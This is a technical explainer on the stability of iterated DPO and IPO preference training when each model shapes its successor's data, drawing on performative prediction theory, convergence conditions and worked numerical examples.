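# Stability of iterated preference optimization when training data depends on the model

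## Preference optimization in rounds, and how the model comes to shape its own data

Preference optimization tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or a program picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Developers building a chatbot do this after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions.

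Developers can run preference optimization once, on a fixed set of comparisons, but many now run it in rounds. In each round, the latest model generates answers, a judge compares them, and the next model trains on the result. A fixed dataset contains answers from an earlier model, which resemble the current model's output less and less as training continues. Generating new answers each round removes this mismatch, but it also means that each model partly determines the data its successor learns from, so errors and biases can fade or compound over the rounds.

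### Policies, pairs and the reference

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. Researchers call a model described this way a policy. A preference pair consists of a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$ to the same prompt.

Pairs alone set no limit on how far training should go, so the usual methods add a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before preference training, and penalize distance from it. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours answers that are rare under the reference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, first fits a reward model, a separate network that gives each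 answer a score $r(x,y)$, and then looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL coefficient is $\tau$, and a large $\tau$ keeps the policy close to the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. Both protections are weaker when training is repeated in rounds, because the reference may also change.

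### The DPO and IPO losses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that each answer has a score and that only the difference between two scores determines how often one answer beats the other:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

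The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective has a known form: it multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)$ and rescales. Solving that relation for the score gives $\tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and the extra term cancels when one subtracts one score from another. What remains is a margin,

$$h_\pi(y_w,y_l) = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

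which measures how far training has shifted the policy toward the winner, relative to the reference. DPO minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma(\tau\, h_\pi(y_w,y_l))\big],$$

where $D$ is the dataset of pairs. A pair pulls hardest when its margin has the wrong sign. The pull weakens as the margin grows but never quite reaches zero.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which keeps the penalty and drops the scores. It seeks the policy whose answers most often beat answers drawn from some sampling distribution $\mu$, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence. On a dataset of pairs this becomes, up to a constant factor,

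$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\left(h_\pi(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, while IPO works on preference probabilities directly. The difference matters when one answer always wins. Under Bradley–Terry, such an answer has an infinitely higher score, and DPO drives the loser's probability to zero whatever the value of $\tau$. IPO's loss targets a margin of $1/(2\tau)$ and penalizes overshooting. With two answers and a reference that splits evenly between them, the winner ends up with probability $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, about 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% at $\tau = 0.1$. An answer can also win every comparison by luck. One that people prefer 80% of the time wins three comparisons out of three about half the time. When Azar and colleagues trained both methods on three invented answers with one comparison per pair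 and a consistent ranking, DPO converged to a single answer at every $\tau$ they tried, and IPO stayed near the reference when $\tau$ was large. This was a toy experiment, and they acknowledge that stopping training early also curbs the problem.

### One round, and then the next

A round goes like this:

1. Take a batch of prompts, from a fixed list or from users.
2. Sample two or more answers to each prompt from the latest model, perhaps mixed with answers from another source.
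3. Have a judge compare the answers, and store a winner and a loser for each prompt. The judge may be a person, a reward model or the language model itself.
4. Train on the pairs with the DPO or IPO loss, against the current reference.
5. Put the trained model in the place of the old one.
6. Optionally, reset the reference to the new model.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) use a typical loop of this kind as the baseline for their own method. A language model with 3 billion parameters generates answers to the training prompts, a separate reward model with 13 billion parameters scores them, and the scores determine the new pairs. The loop runs for three rounds, each a single pass over the data at $\tau = 0.1$, and the policy from one round serves as the reference for the next. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which concerns a model that describes features inside another network, uses two rounds and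 resets the reference in the same way. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) instead describes repeated passes of a DPO variant with the reference frozen at the starting model.

In the second round the loss formula is the same but its inputs are not. Writing $\pi_t$ for the policy at the start of round $t$, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_\pi \mathcal{L}\big(\pi;\ \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)},\ D(\pi_t)\big).$$

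In the first round, the reference model and the preference data can both come from outside the training process. In later rounds, one or both depend on what the previous round produced.

The two-answer example shows how much the optional last step, resetting the reference, can matter. If the same answer wins every comparison and training uses IPO at $\tau = 1$, the first round gives that answer a probability of 62%. With a fixed reference, the second round returns the same policy. With a reset, training measures the margin from the previous round's policy and adds another $1/(2\tau)$, so the winner's probability rises to 73% after two rounds and 82% after three. Ten such rounds, all at $\tau = 1$, reach 99.3%, the same probability that a single round at $\tau = 0.1$ would give.

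Resetting the reference may still be worthwhile. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank the loser above the winner if the reference favours the loser by more than $1/(2\tau)$ in log probability. Resetting the reference allows later rounds to correct this mistake, which a fixed reference would preserve.

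### Four routes from the model to its next training set

The model affects what its successor learns through the answers that the judge compares, the reference, the labels, and the users.

The answers are the most direct route. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, classify iterated DPO as an on-policy method because the current policy generates the candidates. Developers can dilute this. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, write the sampling distribution as

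$$\mu_t = \lambda\, \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_0,$$

where $\pi_0$ is a fixed source, such as a frozen earlier model, and $\lambda$ is the on-policy share. At $\lambda = 1$ every answer comes from the latest model. Whatever that model no longer produces then disappears from the comparisons, and the loss has nothing to hold on to there. Azar and colleagues work through a case with three possible answers where sampling covers only two. The pairs fix the ratio between those two, the third can have any probability at all, and infinitely many policies minimize the loss.

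The on-policy share does not show, however, whether an answer's label depends on its source. In the DPO experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), the winning answer in later cycles always comes from the latest checkpoint, and in the main setup the losing answer comes from the original model. Half the answers in that setup are on-policy, so $\lambda = 1/2$, but each answer's source determines its label. The formula above does not describe this case because it draws both answers independently from the same mixture.

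The reference comes next, and here too there is a dial. Chen and colleagues let it follow the latest model to a degree $\alpha$:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha},$$

with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a fixed base. At $\alpha = 0$ the reference never moves, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the latest model. Fu and Xue describe the danger at the upper end: a model that has learned from mislabelled pairs becomes the anchor for the next round, so the error carries over into the next objective. Roe and colleagues have some evidence on this. They seeded a model with a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and ran the loop in two ways. When each cycle started from the last checkpoint and used it as the reference, the trait often grew stronger. When each cycle went back to the original model, it mostly did not. But the two versions differ in their starting weights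 as well as in $\alpha$, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

Labels are independent of the model only as long as the judge is. In self-rewarding training, the model scores its own answers, so the judge depends completely on the model. A reward model that developers retrain on the policy's latest answers depends on the policy less directly. Even freezing the reward model leaves some dependence. Wang and colleagues describe how a frozen reward model goes stale because it learned to score answers from the initial policy, and the policy's answers look less and less like those as training proceeds. Its errors then depend on how the policy has changed.

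Finally, users of a deployed product supply both prompts and feedback. Roe and colleagues note that people's preferences may drift toward tendencies the model already has, and that companies often update models on fresh data from user interactions and from A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model this drift with an equation in which users' taste moves part of the way toward the average features of the model's output each round. Their model retrains by imitating the answers users select, which is simpler than DPO or IPO, but it also influences its later training data by changing users' preferences.

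A developer can set $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, which cover the answers and the reference, but can't set users' preferences. Chen and colleagues record preferences among $K$ candidate answers in a matrix $P$, whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$, and they hold $P$ fixed from round to round. The two parameters therefore don't cover a judge or a public that changes with the model, since that changes $P$ itself.

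### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning | Low values | High values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ | KL coefficient | policy moves far in one round | policy stays near the reference |
| $\alpha$ | reference tracking | 0: fixed reference | 1: reference reset every round |
| $\lambda$ | on-policy share | 0: no answers from the latest model | 1: all answers from the latest model |

Notation differs between papers, and the same letter can stand for different quantities. Rafailov and colleagues write $\beta$ for the KL coefficient, and DPO papers generally follow them. Azar and colleagues write $\tau$. Chen and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse, $1/\tau$, so $\beta = 0.1$ is a weak penalty in a DPO paper but a strong one, $\tau = 10$, in theirs. Fu and Xue define $\beta$ as the strength of the constraint but warn that a large $\beta$ may let the policy move too far from the reference, which is the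 opposite of its effect in the loss they print. Wei and colleagues use $\tau$ for how sharply users discriminate between answers and $\beta$ for how fast users' tastes drift. All formulas here use $\tau$ for the KL coefficient, converted where necessary.

Even after conversion, the penalty can have a stronger effect in one method than in the other at the same value of $\tau$, because DPO weighs it against scores that have no upper limit, while IPO weighs it against probabilities between 0 and 1.

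### Settling, oscillating, collapsing

Over many rounds, a loop can settle, oscillate or collapse. It settles if the policy changes less and less, approaching a distribution over answers that another round would leave the same. It oscillates if probability keeps moving back and forth between answers. It collapses if nearly all the probability ends up on one answer, so that the entropy $-\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$, a measure of spread where $\pi_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, goes to zero.

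A collapsed policy has also converged in the strict mathematical sense, because it has stopped changing. "Collapse" is still a useful separate term because a model with one answer to each prompt is a very different product from one with several. Collapse is a matter of degree, so Chen and colleagues call a policy $\varepsilon$-collapsed once its top answer has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, for a chosen small $\varepsilon$. Low entropy doesn't identify every policy that becomes extreme. In the runs by Roe and colleagues where a trait grew stronger, the spread of the model's output at first increased too.

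A stable loop can also settle on a bad policy. Chen and colleagues prove that iterated IPO settles under a condition that depends on $P$ only through the size of its departures from one half. Reversing every label, so that the worse answer wins wherever the better one used to, flips the signs of those departures but not their size. The guarantee therefore still holds, but the loop settles on a policy that leans toward the answers people like least.

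A bad end state is harder to notice when users' preferences drift. Wei and colleagues find that training only on answers that users selected can settle on any single item, good or bad, and that a large enough early lead locks an item in. By then users' tastes have shifted to match, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, draws a general distinction between stable and optimal models. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it induces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it induces. If retraining converges, it reaches a stable model, which need not be optimal.

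## When repeated retraining settles: the theory of performative prediction

Performative prediction is the study of models that change the data they later learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Institutions usually handle shifting data by retraining on newer data. If the model causes the shift, each retraining shifts the data again, and it isn't obvious that the process ever settles.

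### The framework

A distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\cdot)$ assigns to each model, with parameters $\theta$, the distribution of data that results from deploying it. In a preference loop, the model is the policy, and the data are the labelled pairs built from its answers. The map is fixed, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution.

Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss of model $\theta$ on a data point $z$. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that it induces:

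$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Here $\theta$ appears twice, once in the data and once in the loss. Retraining changes only the second and leaves the data as the previous model made them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization. A stable model is a fixed point, $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = G(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})$, and an optimal model $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}$ minimizes $\mathrm{PR}$.

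### The convergence theorem

The theorem has three assumptions. (Perdomo and colleagues write $\beta$ for the constant $L$.)

- The loss is strongly convex in $\theta$, with constant $\gamma$: it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative $\gamma$.
- The loss is smooth, with constant $L$: its gradient in $\theta$ changes by at most $L$ times the change in $\theta$ or in $z$.
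- The distribution map has sensitivity $\varepsilon$: $W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$. The earth mover's distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/L$, retraining converges from any starting point to a unique stable model. Convergence is linear, with each round multiplying the distance to that model by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$. When this factor is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance more than a thousandfold.

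The proof compares what happens after two different models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. On the data from $\theta'$, the average gradient at $G(\theta')$ is zero, because $G(\theta')$ minimizes the loss there. (This holds if the minimum lies inside the allowed range; the edge takes a little more care.) Now switch to the data from $\theta$. By sensitivity the data move by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$, and by smoothness the gradient at $G(\theta')$ moves by at most $L$ times as much. Strong convexity gives a bound in the other direction: a point at distance $\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|$ from the new minimum has a gradient of at least $\gamma$ times that distance. Together,

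$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

When the factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction. It brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one fixed point.

The result can fail if any one assumption is dropped. Suppose the loss is $y\theta$, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and all the data sit at $y = \varepsilon\theta_t$. The loss is linear in $\theta$, so it is convex but not strongly convex. Its minimum is at the end of the range with the opposite sign to $\theta_t$, so the models alternate between $1$ and $-1$ for any positive $\varepsilon$, however small. Perdomo and colleagues also construct a strongly convex loss with a kink, for which retraining alternates between $2$ and $-1/(2\varepsilon)$.

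Without bounded sensitivity, a stable model may not exist. If the data jump from 1 to 0 as $\theta$ passes one half, no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds the sensitivity, and retraining with squared loss makes $\theta$ alternate between 1 and 0. Something similar might happen in iterated RLHF if a retrained reward model abruptly reversed its ranking of two answers.

### A worked example

Take squared loss, $(y-\theta)^2$, and data whose mean is $m + \varepsilon\theta$. The best prediction under squared loss is the mean, so each retraining gives

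$$\theta' = m + \varepsilon\theta.$$

Here $\gamma = L = 2$ and the threshold is 1. The table starts from $\theta = 0$ with $m = 1$.

| Round | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 1.2$ | $\varepsilon = -1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 | 1.59 |
| Stable value $m/(1-\varepsilon)$ | 2 | −5 | 0.45 |

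The model converges at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and diverges at $\varepsilon = 1.2$. At $\varepsilon = -1.2$, where the data move in the opposite direction to the prediction, it oscillates with growing amplitude. (The theorem's sensitivity is the absolute value of $\varepsilon$, so it is 1.2 in both cases.) A stable value exists in all three columns, but in the last two, retraining moves the model away from it unless the model starts exactly there. At $\varepsilon = 1$ there is no stable value, and $\theta$ grows by $m$ every round.

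This example meets the bound in the theorem exactly, so no better general threshold is possible. A particular loop can still converge well above the threshold, so exceeding it is weak evidence that the loop will diverge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains a credit-scoring model on data from 18,357 people, who adjust three of their features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. In this simulation $\gamma$ was about 0.054 and $L$ was at least 2, so the threshold was at most 0.027. Only one of the values they tried, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, met the condition, but retraining also converged at other small values and diverged only when $\varepsilon$ was large.

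### Stable models that are not optimal

In the table's example, the stable model is also optimal if the spread of the data stays constant, because its prediction equals the mean of the data it induces and the only remaining loss comes from noise. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that the two models can differ when the standard deviation of the data also depends on the model, as $s_0 + s\theta$. The loss of the stable model then exceeds the optimal loss by a fraction $s^2/(1-\varepsilon)^2$. With $m = s_0 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = s = 0.5$, retraining converges to $\theta = 2$, where the prediction is right on average but the data have variance 4, so the loss is 4. The optimal model, $\theta = 0$, is off by 1 on average, but the data have variance 1, so its loss is 2. Retraining can't find this model because each round treats the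 spread of the data as given.

The optimal model can instead influence outcomes more than the stable one does. Perdomo and colleagues consider a coin whose bias depends on a feature $x = \pm 1$ and on the prediction: heads has probability $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, and the model predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta x$. The stable model is $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, these are 0.25 and 0.33. The more extreme model is slightly wrong about the coin, but it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to low loss, which a model can achieve by making people more predictable.

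Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between any stable and any optimal model:

$$\|\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\| \le \frac{2L_z\,\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where $L_z$ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in a data point. When sensitivity is low relative to $\gamma$, the two are close and stability is a reasonable goal. When it isn't, the bound allows a large gap, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, argue for minimizing the performative risk directly. That is harder. The performative risk can be concave even when every condition of the convergence theorem holds, so Miller and colleagues look for extra conditions that make it convex.

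### Partial training and data with a memory

Preference training rarely minimises the loss fully within a round, and often makes only a single pass over the data. Perdomo and colleagues also analyse the extreme case of one gradient step per round. They prove that training converges under a stricter condition, which approaches $\varepsilon < \gamma/(L+\gamma)$ as the steps shrink. They leave open whether this condition is necessary.

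In the worked example, smaller steps help only when $\theta$ swings back and forth. Suppose each round moves $\theta$ halfway to the new minimum. At $\varepsilon = -1.2$ the sequence becomes 0, 0.5, 0.45, 0.455 and settles almost at once. At $\varepsilon = 1.2$ it becomes 0, 0.5, 1.05, 1.66, which still diverges, though more slowly than before.

A fixed distribution map is a poor description of users, whose tastes carry over from one round to the next, as in the model of drifting tastes by Wei and colleagues. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the new distribution depend on the old one as well as on the model, $d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)$. Instead of a stable model they look for a stable pair: a distribution that stays the same while the model is in use, and a model that is the best fit to that distribution. If $\varepsilon$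 bounds the response both to a change of model and to a change in the previous data, retraining converges when

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{L}{\gamma}\right) < 1.$$

When $L = \gamma$, the threshold falls from 1 to one half. Brown and colleagues use a variant of the worked example to show that the stricter condition is necessary. In this variant, the data are at $1 + \varepsilon d + \varepsilon\theta$. Retraining sets $\theta$ equal to the latest $d$, so the two influences add up and successive models follow $\theta' = 1 + 2\varepsilon\theta$. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, retraining would settle without memory, but here it follows the same recursion as the runaway column of the table.

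Memory can also stabilize retraining. In another of their examples, only part of the population responds to the new model each round, and the rest stays the same. If half responds, retraining settles at $\varepsilon = -1.2$, just as it did with half-steps. Brown and colleagues also study groups that respond with different delays, and find that the ordinary threshold $\gamma/L$ is enough for convergence. In their version of the credit simulation, with three such groups, retraining converged even at $\varepsilon = 25$. Waiting for all groups to catch up before retraining required fewer training runs but took longer overall.

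When the data also depends on earlier models, a model no longer has a single performative risk. Brown and colleagues instead use the loss the model would reach if the institution deployed it forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this definition considers only strategies that deploy a single model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. Its goal is a stable sequence of models, one for which no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence induced. This is a weaker kind of stability, since the models may keep changing.

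### Neural networks and policies

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the original theorem doesn't apply to one. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, get around this by measuring changes in the model's predictions instead. Squared loss, for example, is strongly convex in the prediction even when it isn't in the network's weights. They prove convergence if

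$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma} < 1,$$

where $M$ bounds the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, and $C$ limits how far deployment can reduce the frequency of any kind of input.

The theorem requires a stricter notion of sensitivity, based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which becomes infinite if one model's data include cases that never occur under the other. Mofakhami and colleagues show that the theorem fails with the earth mover's distance by constructing, for any value of $\varepsilon$, a model that alternates between two settings forever. The original conference version guaranteed convergence to a unique set of predictions. The corrected version guarantees this only if the set of functions the model can represent is convex, and otherwise guarantees only convergence to a small neighbourhood of a stable model. The average of two networks usually requires a larger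 network, so networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex set, and the weaker guarantee is the relevant one in practice.

Language models trained on preferences are also policies, and *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to policies that change both the rewards and the transitions between states. The paper gives an example with one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the policy takes $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. Whenever $\theta$ is above zero, $b$ has the higher reward and retraining drops $a$ altogether, so the stable policy always takes $b$ and gets a reward of $\tfrac12$ per step. A policy that takes $a$ a quarter of the time averages more, at $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$.

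To guarantee convergence, Mandal and colleagues add a quadratic penalty on how often the policy takes each action in each state. With $S$ states, a discount factor $g$ for future rewards, and sensitivities $\varepsilon_r$ for rewards and $\varepsilon_p$ for transitions, the weight of the penalty must exceed

$$\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-g)^4}.$$

A large enough penalty always works, but the required size can be extreme. With a single state, $g = 0.9$, $\varepsilon_r = 0.1$ and fixed transitions, the formula gives 24,000, which would swamp rewards of order 1 and leave little for the policy to optimize. The formula gives a sufficient condition, so much smaller penalties may also work.

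### Finite samples

So far each round has had unlimited data. With a fixed number $N$ of fresh samples per round, retraining never settles exactly, even when $\varepsilon$ is well below the threshold. Kabra and Patel calculate the error for the worked example. Starting from zero, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance from the stable value after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{m^2\varepsilon^{2T}}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\varepsilon^{2T}}{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

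The first term is the remaining distance, and it goes to zero. The second approaches $\sigma^2/(N(1-\varepsilon^2))$. A single estimate from $N$ samples without feedback has squared error $\sigma^2/N$. Feedback multiplies this by 1.3 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, by 5.3 at 0.9 and by 50 at 0.99. Kabra and Patel propose either slowly increasing the number of samples or keeping it constant and adding a penalty, which grows each round, on distance from the latest model.

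The extra error comes from earlier rounds. A chance error in one model shifts the next model's data, and part of it survives. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive the general rule for this inheritance, in which the variance $V_t$ after round $t$ (scaled by sample size) follows

$$V_{t+1} = J_t V_t J_t^{\top} + \Sigma_t.$$

Here $\Sigma_t$ is the new sampling error and $J_t$ is the derivative of the retraining map, which equals $\varepsilon$ in the worked example. Gao and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated lending market with 10,000 borrowers per round. Under strong feedback, with a derivative of about 0.57, standard 95% confidence intervals that left out inherited error contained the target model only 88.8% of the time. Including the inherited error raised this to 94.7%. Under mild feedback, the correction made no visible difference.

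Their test with a language model showed weak feedback. A small router chooses between a fast and a slow mode of a frozen model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each question it draws five candidate answers, and the mode that produced the best one becomes the label for retraining the router. The derivative near the stable point was about 0.07, so only about 7% of an error carried over to the next round. At the stable point, the router chose the slow mode 53% of the time, up from 50%. But the router has only five input features and makes a fifth of its choices at random, which limits how much it can influence its own data. A loop that retrains the whole language model could have much stronger feedback.

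Strong feedback also makes the data less informative. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, and recommends combining the initial model with samples from all later rounds instead of relying on the newest batch.

### When the model's influence is strong

Hardt asks what retraining does when the model's influence is too strong for the convergence theorem. One of his examples is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which lengthens the time people watch them. The average outcome for a video $x$ is

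$$a f^*(x) + b\,h(x),$$

where $f^*$ is a stable signal such as the video's quality, $h$ is the deployed predictor, and $a > 0$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two influences. Retraining minimizes squared loss plus a penalty $\delta f(x)^2$, which gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a f^* + b f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

This is the worked example with a penalty added, applied to every video at once. Retraining converges whenever $|b| < 1+\delta$, and its limit is $f^*$ times $a/(1+\delta-b)$. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge for any amount of feedback. In the runaway column of the table, $\delta = 0.5$ reduces the multiplier from 1.2 to 0.8, and the model settles at 3.33.

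The limit depends on $\delta$, so its size means little, but it ranks the videos by quality. The stable predictor without a penalty is $f^*$ times $a/(1-b)$. When $b$ exceeds 1, this multiple is negative (the $-5$ in the table), which reverses the ranking. Here the penalty leads retraining to a different and better model than the stable one without a penalty.

If only the ranking matters, developers can instead rescale the predictor to a fixed length after each round. Hardt proves that, for positive feedback of any strength, the predictor's direction converges to that of $f^*$ unless it starts exactly opposite. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between them by at most $b/(a+b)$. If clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, this bound is 0.9, so about 22 rounds are enough to reduce the tangent to a tenth of its initial value.

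The ranking result depends on feedback being equally strong for all videos. Hardt's formula for unequal feedback gives each video a limit of $a f^*(x)/(1+\delta-b(x))$. With $a = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, a video with quality $f^*(x) = 1$ and feedback $b(x) = 0.9$ ends up at 1.67, ahead of one with quality 2 and feedback 0.1, at 1.43. Retraining still converges, but to a ranking that favors videos that respond more strongly to promotion.

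The penalty's effect also depends on what it pulls toward. Hardt's penalty pulls toward zero, which stays the same every round. If it pulled toward the latest model instead, the multiplier in the worked example would be $(\varepsilon+\delta)/(1+\delta)$, which is above 1 whenever $\varepsilon$ is. Such a penalty can damp oscillations, but it can't stop steady divergence, however large $\delta$ is. The two penalties resemble a fixed reference ($\alpha = 0$) and a reference that developers reset every round ($\alpha = 1$), though a KL penalty is not quadratic and the analogy proves nothing about DPO or IPO.

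Developers can detect strong feedback before a runaway occurs. Hardt shows that when the environment is otherwise constant and data are plentiful, they can calculate $b$ from two retrainings by dividing the second change in the model by the first and multiplying by $1+\delta$. In the table's second column, the changes are 1 and 1.2, which gives 1.2. The calculation doesn't work if the environment also drifts by itself.

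### Language models trained on their own text

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn from a mixture of real and model-generated text. These results are theorems about perfect training on unlimited data, not experiments. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of real text, $P_t$ the current model, and $\lambda$ the share of training text that comes from $P_t$. Training to predict the next token reproduces the mixture, so

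$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda\,(P_t - P^*).$$

With 10% real text, the gap to $P^*$ shrinks by a tenth each round, so about a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. The gap still closes if the real share declines over time, as long as the shares sum to infinity, as $\tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14, \dots$ do. Shares of $\tfrac14, \tfrac19, \tfrac1{16}, \dots$ have a finite sum and leave half of the original gap permanently.

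Keeping all old text in the training pool greatly slows convergence. If each round adds a constant amount of new text, of which a fraction $q$ is real, the gap after $t$ rounds shrinks only like $t^{-q}$. At $q = 0.1$, reducing the gap tenfold takes on the order of ten billion rounds.

With no real text, $\lambda = 1$, and the model stays where it is only if data is unlimited. In the worked example, pure self-imitation corresponds to $m = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. With $N$ samples per round, the sampling errors accumulate to a variance of $T\sigma^2/N$ after $T$ rounds because nothing pulls the model back. Unlike imitation, a preference loop keeps moving the policy at $\lambda = 1$ even with unlimited data, because the judge still prefers some of the model's answers to others.

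## Iterated IPO and DPO written as a retraining rule

When the judge prefers some answers to others, each round of training changes the policy. For IPO, Chen and colleagues derive an exact formula that takes the policy from one round and returns the policy for the next. They consider a single prompt with $K$ possible answers, so a policy is a list of $K$ probabilities and the preference matrix $P$ describes the judge completely.

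### The IPO solution in closed form

Answer $i$ beats a random draw from the sampling distribution $\mu$ with probability $(P\mu)_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\mu_j$. Call this its win rate. IPO maximizes the policy's average win rate minus the KL penalty:

$$\sum_i \pi_i (P\mu)_i - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the RLHF objective with the win rate in place of the reward, so the solution has the same form:

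$$\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref},i}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(P\mu)_i}{\tau}\right).$$

The loss on pairs leads to the same policy. Let $\theta_i = \tau\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref},i})$ measure how far training has raised answer $i$. Up to a constant factor, the IPO loss is

$$\sum_{i,j}\mu_i\mu_j P_{ij}\left(\theta_i-\theta_j-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\theta_k$ to zero, and using $P_{kj}+P_{jk}=1$, gives

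$$\theta_k - \sum_j \mu_j\theta_j = (P\mu)_k - \tfrac12.$$

The sum on the left is the same for every answer, so $\theta_k$ equals the win rate plus a constant, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

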